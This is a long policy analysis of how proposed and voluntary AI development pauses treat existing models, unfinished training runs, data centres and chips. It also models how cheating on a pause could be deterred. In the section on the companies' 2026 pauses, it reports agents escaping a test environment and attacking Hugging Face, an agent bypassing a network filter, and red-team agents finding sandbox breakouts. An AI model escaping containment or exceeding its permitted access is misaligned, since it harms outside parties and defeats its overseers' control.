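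Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) mocks the 2023 letter by noting that AI has since grown more capable and "humans are still around". Survival so far is weak evidence about the safety of much stronger models, but it makes the letter's GPT-4 threshold hard to defend. A government that adopted the letter's wording now would forbid new models even if they were weaker than ones already on sale.

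Raising the baseline to today's frontier would fix that, but it would also shorten the time a violator needs to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues base their limits on amounts of computation and the date the treaty takes effect, so they don't need to name a model. Article IV bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Article II classes any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP.

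#### Older models

People could keep running older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the parameters of many of them, so governments could not stop people from using those models. Governments could prevent large modifications, since those need many chips.

The developer in the example could therefore keep selling its finished model and train it further using up to a thousandth of the original compute. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would use up that allowance in about seven hours. For further training above 10²² FLOP, the developer would also have to report its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

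Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, suggests a yearly allowance set as a fraction of a model's training compute, perhaps a hundredth. The finished model, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would get 10²⁴ FLOP a year, ten times the treaty's limit, while a model of 10²⁴ FLOP would get 10²², a tenth of the limit. A flat limit suits a pause better because a fraction gives the strongest models the largest allowances, as the EU's one-third rule does.

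The argument about released parameters doesn't apply to closed models, because a government can have those switched off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. But if a treaty exempted released models and shut down closed ones, companies would have a strong reason to release their models before it took effect, and exempting both kinds avoids creating that incentive.

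An exempt model can also improve without any training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), developers can get frontier-level results from a weaker model by giving it longer to reason, sampling many answers, or putting it inside software that breaks a task into steps. The treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting.

The exemption for inference rests on the assumption that older models can't automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once someone has trained a model that can, governments will have to control inference as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors run software over every prompt and answer to detect forbidden research. But inference needs few chips, so inspectors could be confident of detecting it only if they monitored virtually all the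 relevant clusters. The exemption could therefore become harder to police than it was in 2025 as the exempt models improve.

#### Installed chips and unfinished data centres

Article V would let owners keep their chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, gather the chips into declared facilities, and submit a register and update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

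The ban on training would apply at once, but the register could arrive four months later. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A developer that ignored the ban could therefore complete much of a run that size before the register was due. Scher and colleagues expect to find the largest sites within days or weeks, which should prevent this. They also consider staged deadlines, with 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and a further 30 days for those above 10,000, but worry that later stages would give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

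The chips would be exempt only while inspectors could be sure that their site was not training models. Otherwise, the owner would have to power them off. Inspectors might avoid a shutdown by limiting the connections between chips, which would let the owner keep the chips but prevent the training that the treaty forbids. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does.

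The draft treaty has no special rule for unfinished data centres. The developer in the example could complete its building and install chips, as long as it declared them and accepted inspection. It would lose money if it had planned to use the site for training, and owners forced to move their chips might lose more. For the United States, Scher and colleagues point to eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. An owner that keeps its chips and can sell inference has a weaker claim to compensation than one whose property the government takes.

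#### New chips

Under Article VI, factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips from fabrication to installation. Production would stop only at factories where tracking wasn't possible. The treaty doesn't freeze the number of chips, so a company couldn't get a larger allowance by stockpiling them beforehand.

Governments might stockpile chips during the treaty to race ahead after withdrawing. To prevent this, the treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could cap annual production at a level that allowed replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". This natural growth clause doesn't specify a rate. If the world's stock of chips grew by 10 per cent a year, it would be about 60 per cent larger after five years, and at 30 per cent a year it would nearly quadruple. The council decides by consensus, so either country could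 block a cap, and without one the treaty doesn't limit the number of tracked chips.

Sales of chips between member countries would be approved by default. That addresses one fear about freezing national leads. China could not train a model to match the best American ones, but it could buy chips and catch up in hardware. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Chinese officials would like this chance to catch up, but American officials might dislike giving it to them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty gives up America's technological lead.

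Some people want to go further and restrict the hardware itself. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that even perfect safety work at the leading laboratories would gain at most a couple of years before an open model reached the same capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a complete halt in chip production as a feasible last resort, because only a handful of suppliers handle the most difficult steps.

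Scher and colleagues would accept such a halt if tracking failed. Otherwise they prefer supervision, partly because permission to own and make chips gives countries a reason to join. They compare this to nuclear inspections, under which countries without nuclear weapons may have civilian reactors. They also reject tracking only new chips and ignoring the old ones until they become a small share of the total. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall when factories produce more monitored ones.

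### Whether a half-trained model counts as existing

The treaty leaves open whether a checkpoint saved before the cut-off, from the developer's unfinished run, counts as an existing AI. A late checkpoint can probably answer questions and write code, and the treaty defines AI as a computational system that "performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning" or action. Under this definition, the checkpoint looks like an AI created before the agreement, and further training would be post-training, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP.

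On the other hand, the treaty defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, and that run hasn't ended. On this reading there is a single training run, and the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to the whole run. The table shows how the two readings would affect different runs.

| Run at the cut-off | FLOP still needed | If the checkpoint is an existing AI | If it is all one training run |
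|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ planned, 60% complete | 2 × 10²⁶ | Must stop | Must stop |
| 5 × 10²⁶ planned, 99.99% complete | 5 × 10²² | May finish with approval | Must stop |
| 8 × 10²³ planned, 60% complete | 3.2 × 10²³ | Must stop | May finish with approval |

The developer in the example can't finish its run on either reading. It might argue that only operations after the cut-off should count towards the 10²⁴ limit, but the run still needs 200 times that many. Calling the checkpoint an existing AI would help only a frontier developer that had almost finished its run.

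The same label would stop the developer of the small run in the last row from finishing it. The developer could still delete its checkpoint and train an identical model from scratch, because 8 × 10²³ is below the limit for new runs. Drafters could fix this by counting an unfinished run's compute from its start and applying the limit for new runs to the total.

The treaty's article on training has no rule against keeping or running a checkpoint saved before the cut-off. If the checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the developer could give it up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training and then run it for customers. The result might be unpolished, because that is only a three-thousandth of the compute the run had already used. But the model would have been trained with three times as much compute as the developer's finished model, so the developer would get a new frontier model despite losing the last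 40 per cent of the run.

The cut-off date makes this worse, because the treaty exempts whatever exists when it takes effect. A developer that saw a treaty coming six months ahead might have time to train a model of Astra's size. An earlier qualifying date, like the one for Soviet CFC plants, would remove the reward for rushing. Drafters could also exempt only finished models and require developers to hand over the checkpoints of stopped runs for safekeeping. Inspectors would find it hard to prove that no copy remained, but a company would struggle to sell a model it was supposed to have given up.

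### Restricting what companies do with their chips

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* proposes US laws that would regulate how companies divide their compute between uses, or which models they use for research. Neither approach needs a list of existing chips as its baseline.

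#### All compute for outside customers

In the simplest version, frontier companies would have to use all their compute to run models for external customers. Any compute they couldn't sell would stand idle. The developer in the example would have to stop its unfinished training run, but it could still earn money from its finished model, open the data centre and take delivery of its chips.

This exemption covers a use, and the exempt capacity can grow without limit. If the company doubled its chips, it would have to sell twice as much inference, and it couldn't use any of the new capacity for training until the pause ended. It would then have twice as many chips to train with. AI Futures Project calls this a stopgap and identifies two weaknesses. Companies might produce training data early and save it, and their engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

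A company could also disguise its own work as customer use. It could rent its model to a friendly firm, which would generate a million worked solutions, keep the best and sell them to the company. All the compute would be recorded as serving an outside customer. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check compliance.

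A milder version would require a company to use, for example, 70 per cent of its compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and would let it use the remaining 5 per cent to improve its models. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, so any discovery useful for building stronger models would also help its competitors. Because the limit is a percentage, the amount of compute allowed for improving models would grow with the company. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 for this purpose, and if it expanded to 300,000 chips it could use 15,000.

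#### Models at least nine months old

Another proposal would let companies keep training models, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research. A model finished on 1 January could be used for this from 1 October. The exemption has no fixed cut-off date, so each new model qualifies in turn.

The rule is meant to slow the cycle in which a new model helps build its successor. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims, and it gives the public access to a model before the company uses it internally for research. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company bars newly trained frontier models from work on future ones for 14 days, except for safety work, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require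 60 to 90 days.

A moving exemption would stop restricting anything partway through a long pause in training, because every model would qualify nine months after the last run ended. A two-year pause would also need a fixed cutoff, such as a ban on using any model finished after the pause was announced.

Companies would also dispute when a model finished training. If every update reset that date, a company might put off fixing a security flaw, much as power plant owners avoided upgrades that would end their exemption. If no update did, the company could continuously improve a nine-month-old model. A small allowance for further training, like the draft treaty's, would be a reasonable compromise.

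#### What an American rule would do to the lead over China

Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If only American companies had to use nine-month-old models for research, their AI assistants would be two or three months behind the best ones available to Chinese researchers. A nine-month delay therefore looks long for a rule that applies to only one country.

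But ChinaTalk doubts that such limits would make the United States lose its lead. Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and copy methods that American laboratories have already tested, and they are short of chips. Without American work to follow, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow too. This argument applies to a slowdown, but a complete stop is riskier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

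### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a plan for an international agreement. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters.

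The baseline is a capability level well above today's frontier. If Plan A's agreement were already in force, the developer in the example could probably finish everything it had started, but it would have to admit inspectors to its data centre. Companies would also have six years' notice of the pause, long enough to complete any construction under way in 2029 and to replace their chips. They would therefore find it hard to argue in 2035 that the pause had upset their plans.

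A capability limit leaves weaker competitors more room to catch up than a compute limit does. Under the draft treaty, a company whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could not legally train a rival to a model that took 10²⁶. Under Plan A, it might be able to continue up to the common capability limit. But inspectors would have to deal with runs that might pass the limit before they ended. They could test checkpoints and stop a run when its model got too close. Such tests can miss abilities that emerge with a little more training, so the limit would need a wide safety margin.

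Plan A also exempts growth in compute, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier faster each year. Kokotajlo defended the general approach, telling Semafor, "We’re not exactly de-growthers." Whether five years of growing compute is safe depends on how quickly inspectors could detect a violation.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a pause built into chips. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the idea for a general audience in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips designed only for inference on approved models. Owners would phase out the old chips as factories made more inference-only ones. According to the English version in Mint, such a pause could last a decade or more, depending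 partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

A specialised chip might lack operations that training needs, or it might have one model's parameters built into its circuits. The second design would amount to the strictest modification rule in any of these drafts, since nobody could change the exempt model without making a new chip. It would also prevent the developer from correcting a dangerous flaw by retraining. Companies already make chips for single models, and although few customers want them because frontier models change so often, a pause would make them more attractive.

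This replacement rule gives the owner a machine that can do only the permitted part of the old one's work, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty let a navy replace an old battleship with a new one. The rule might also help the pause last, because anyone who had bought chips for a particular model would lose money when a better model came out.

#### The years before the old chips are gone

The old chips could still train models until the phase-out was complete. Suppose a company has 100,000 training-capable chips and retires 20,000 of them each year, leaving 60,000 after two years. If Astra took five months on 100,000 chips, it needed about 500,000 chip-months. If the compute needed to match Astra kept falling by a factor of three each year, matching it after two years would take about 56,000 chip-months, or less than a month on the remaining chips.

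Efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, since companies could no longer test new methods at full scale. Even so, for the first few years the pause would depend mostly on inspectors and much less on the new chips. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would need to register the vast majority of existing chips and check that none was being used for training. He thinks business records would make that manageable, because companies that buy millions of dollars' worth of equipment report it to the tax authorities, but he concedes that the verification tools still need work. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that states might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of chips.

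The design gives companies a reason to stockpile that the 2025 draft treaty mostly avoids. If production of training-capable chips is about to end, each one becomes more valuable, and companies and governments will order as many as they can. The drafters would also need a precise cut-off, because the factory in the example would never make any of the 50,000 chips it had not yet produced, while any already in a warehouse would presumably be registered and later phased out.

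#### Who owns the approved models

Under a ten-year pause, companies with approved models would face no new frontier competitors. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

Smaller companies make the same objection to shorter pauses. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, puts its model about six months behind the leaders. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a privately coordinated slowdown on similar grounds. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they made an illegal deal to slow development. A treaty or statute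 would remove the need for a deal between companies, but the leading companies would still have the best models.

Governments could regulate prices or require the leading companies to rent their models to competitors on fair terms, as they do with some pipelines and telephone networks. Guthmann imagines a more drastic remedy, in which the parameters of frontier models are public and anyone may fine-tune them within limits. That would end the leading companies' advantage, but nobody could recall the models if they turned out to be dangerous. Regulated access is safer, though it needs a regulator that can resist pressure from a few very rich companies for ten years.

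### The same developer under each design

The table shows how each design would apply to the example. For Plan A, the example is set after the 2029 agreement takes effect and before the 2035 pause begins.

| Design | Finished model | Run 60% complete | Half-built data centre | Chips on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Stays in use | Stops for at least six months | Continues | Delivered |
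| PauseAI | May need approval | Stops unless proved safe | Continues | Delivered, with tracking |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Stays in use, with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training | Stops | Continues, then inspectors monitor it | Delivered if tracked |
| All compute for customers | Serves customers only | Stops | Opens for customers only | Delivered for customers only |
| Nine-month rule | Assists AI research once nine months old | Continues | Continues | Delivered |
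| Plan A, before 2035 | Stays in use | Continues in an audited cluster | Continues, with audits | Delivered and counted |
| Hardwired pause | Stays in use if approved | Stops | Continues, eventually with inference-only chips | Cancelled if not yet made |

The Sanders bill would do nearly the reverse of the draft treaty, stopping the building and letting the run continue.

Most of these designs would let a developer start selling a model it had finished but not yet released. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, favours a negotiated freeze with China on both training and release, according to NPR. Her version would keep an unreleased model inside the company. Drafters would still have to decide whether the company's own researchers could use it, since a ban on release would not by itself stop them.

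The hardwired pause would probably produce the largest claims for compensation, because it would cancel orders and shorten the useful life of installed chips. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts more than 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States and puts expected investment by five technology companies at about $700 billion in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. If a pause made a tenth of that compute useless, the loss would be about $52 billion. But much of this capacity could still serve customers, and a company that hadn't yet paid for its chips might negotiate a cancellation. A government that paid the full contract price would reward companies for signing large contracts just before a pause.

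How a pause treats unfinished runs also affects companies that have already chosen to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rules should not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories or countries. In November 2026 Anthropic announced it had postponed pretraining its next model until January to improve security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If a pause in December had let companies finish runs already under way, Anthropic would have had no new run to finish, while a competitor that started in November could have completed its model.

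## What the AI companies' own pauses of 2026 left running

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work four times in the second half of 2026, including Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run. No law required these pauses, so each company chose what to stop and what to exempt, and both continued most of their work.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI models that act through software tools) escaped a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its next model, Astra, and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

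On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

Smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or tools with possible internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the secured systems first, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains.

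A "smaller-scale" run at OpenAI can still be large. Astra's run used more than 100,000 chips and was the company's largest ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run on half as many chips would be smaller, but it would use up the 2025 draft treaty's whole allowance for post-training in under an hour and a half, even if the chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40 per cent utilisation.

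OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it may not have delayed the release.

### OpenAI's September pause

An agent in a training run was supposed to use only stored copies of web pages, but on 20 September it got around a network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

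That wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI paused pretraining. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of those models. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could continue, because a model in pretraining learns to predict text and doesn't use tools. OpenAI's account of the restart mentions only reinforcement learning and internal inference, which fits the second reading and also suggests that customers kept their access.

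Both resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the incident, and OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart only in late October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, also found several new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Their work tested OpenAI's security and would not have shown whether training had stopped.

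OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved in the incident. That is stricter than anything else either company did with unfinished work, though OpenAI could keep the checkpoints without breaking that promise.

### Anthropic's two pauses

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared OpenAI's August pause with one at Anthropic. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises a task) for several weeks. Because the pause applied only to those environments, the same model could presumably keep training in ones that Anthropic considered safer.

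The other pause postponed the pretraining run, which had not begun. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the run would start at least six weeks late. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its models' parameters better against theft and improve the models' alignment, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

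Smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that this would make up for part of the delay but by no means all. A rough calculation supports him. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year, six weeks of research would cut it by about 12 per cent. A four-month run would then finish about two weeks sooner, recovering a third of the delay. If the factor were ten a year, the research would recover about two thirds.

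Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that speed, even if progress stopped for six weeks, a year would include about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate.

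Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run start. A company with a private plan could exaggerate a delay by claiming it had meant to start earlier. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

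### Four different lines

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller-scale training, evaluations, customer products | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on weaker models, and probably customer access | 11 days at most |
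| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Presumably training in other environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | The start of the next pretraining run | Smaller-scale research, product releases | At least six weeks |

In three of the cases, the companies were mainly worried about what models might do during training. A model that is practising with tools can attack another company's website, so it made sense to stop some reinforcement learning and continue pretraining. A pause meant to hold capability steady would need to cover both kinds of training. Under the terms of OpenAI's August pause, a company could have pretrained a larger model, and under those of Anthropic's November pause, it could have kept improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

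Neither company appears to have limited its total compute or its chip purchases. The developer in the earlier example could have complied with all four pauses while completing its data centre and receiving its 50,000 chips. Some of the freed capacity probably went to safety work. OpenAI's new monitoring alone increases the compute needed for the inference it covers by an estimated 20 per cent. But once a pause ended, the company could use all its chips for training, including any that had arrived during the pause.

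### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei has argued for slowing down in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September and its sequel of 30 November. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement.

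The sequel sets out the law he wants, which would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait, and the law would make narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial and applies only to models that advance the frontier.

The rule exempts older models, so AI-assisted research would never stop. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. Its researchers would lack the newest model 12 per cent of the time with a 14-day wait and 75 per cent of the time with a 90-day wait. Throughout the wait they could use the previous model, and the rule would not limit how many copies of it the company ran.

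Whether the wait applies depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A company that released three small improvements instead of one large one might never trigger it, much as a series of small modifications can stay under the EU's one-third threshold. The safety exception is also hard to enforce. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could reasonably count as either.

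Amodei also wants a law to slow the most powerful models directly. He considers capping the compute companies use to raise capabilities, but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability levels without matching safeguards. Companies whose models stayed below those levels could add as many chips as they liked. His proposal gives existing models less protection than most of the draft agreements do. According to Mynavi News's summary, the authorities could also halt a company's internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

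### Altman and Brockman's evolving limit

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do.

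Altman and Brockman would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores on 22 November. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)). If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, and the recent model about 47 per cent.

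This limit would exempt most progress after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's 2023 score would have permitted nearly all of it, unless a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens hides some improvement in pretraining.

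As under Plan A, weaker companies could catch up. If the common ceiling were 0.70, OpenAI could continue from 0.76, and a competitor at 0.91 would have more room to improve. But OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which other companies can't test their models on, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies train on different mixtures of data. Altman and Brockman don't explain who would enforce a limit or what would happen to a model already past it when the rule took effect.

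### What a binding pause would add

These cases show that a large developer can stop some kinds of work within days and review the rest one workload at a time. A regulator could ask for the same records. The cases also suggest that companies would first request exemptions for smaller-scale research and sales to customers, since both companies protected these during their pauses.

The companies' own pauses are poor evidence of how companies would behave if a pause were mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop and what would count as ready to restart. No outside deadline gave them a reason to rush, and no pause lasted long enough to raise questions about replacing chips. A company can also drop a voluntary commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported.

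It is hard to tell how much the pauses harmed the companies. OpenAI describes "a real competitive cost" from the September pause, but gives no figure in its statement with Altman and Brockman. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the pretraining delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay was harmless.

Outside checks may improve, since six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to CNA (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but they have withheld some of it to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An evaluator would need to see at least the training schedule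 and the cluster logs to confirm that a run had not started.

#### Why competitors can't simply agree on exemptions

In August, Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). Acting alone is also legally safer, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output.

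Holland & Knight says the outcome would depend heavily on how a court classified the agreement. If its sole purpose was to restrict output, it would be illegal whatever its effects, and a safety justification would probably not make it legal. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies that funded safety research together but set their own development schedules would be in a stronger legal position than companies that agreed to slow down together.

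Exemptions could make an agreement look worse. If two companies agree to start no new training runs but to finish those under way, and only one has a run under way, only that company gets a new model. A third company outside the talks may then lose customers to the company with the new model. To write the clause, the two would also have to tell each other how far their runs had got, which competitors normally keep secret. It would be easier to defend a shared rule that models with a certain dangerous ability must pass certain tests, because that rule doesn't depend on who started first.

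In his September essay, Amodei suggested that companies in democratic countries might jointly limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Officials who granted a waiver would have to examine each exemption, because the companies requesting the waiver would also have training runs to finish.

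## Models of a pause during which compute keeps growing

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were too short for much new hardware to arrive. In a pause of several years, new chips could matter more than the ones installed at the start. If compute doubles every six months, it will be 16 times larger after two years. A training run that would have taken 100 days when the pause began would then take about six, if it could use all the new chips efficiently. A government expecting months of warning before a rival finished a forbidden run might have less than a week.

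Six months is probably too short a doubling time for a country's chips. That figure comes from the growth of compute used in training runs, which rose partly because runs got longer. The world's stock of computing power from Nvidia chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. At that rate it doubles about every ten months, and after two years the 100-day run would take 19 days. Growth may also slow. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain more.

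### How a follower reaches a frozen frontier

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper, Texas A&M economist Li Gan models a long pause. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, stop improving their AI while their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan asks how long the follower would take to reach the level where the leader stopped if it cheated.

He measures capability on an index. Zero is AI that automates machine learning engineering, and one is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress follows this equation:

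progress per month = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

Research speed is assumed to grow with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles it. Better models make research more productive. At full speed, the leader gets from zero to one in 18 months.

The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader:

follower's progress per month = own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader

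When the pause begins, the leader is at zero on the index and the follower is six months behind, a gap of about 0.058. On Gan's figures, the follower at first gains about 0.0062 a month by learning from the leader and 0.0014 from its own research. It needs 12 months to close the gap because it has less left to learn as it gets closer. At its initial speed, it would need less than eight.

If the follower keeps to the pause for two years and then cheats, the gap and the amount it can learn from the leader each month are the same, but it has 16 times as much compute, so its own research is four times as fast. It catches up in 5.74 months, compared with 8.61 months if it cheats after one year. The catch-up time falls much less than the length of a training run does, because extra chips don't speed up learning from the leader and have diminishing returns in research.

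The initial 12 months is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up with a halted United States. The model shows how that time shrinks while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

### The price of deterring a cheat

The leader can answer a secret programme only if inspectors find it before the follower catches up. Gan therefore asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. He gives each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

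| Outcome for a country | Value before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race. A country with a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection would expect a payoff of about 2.5 from cheating, the same as from complying. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret programme before it catches up.

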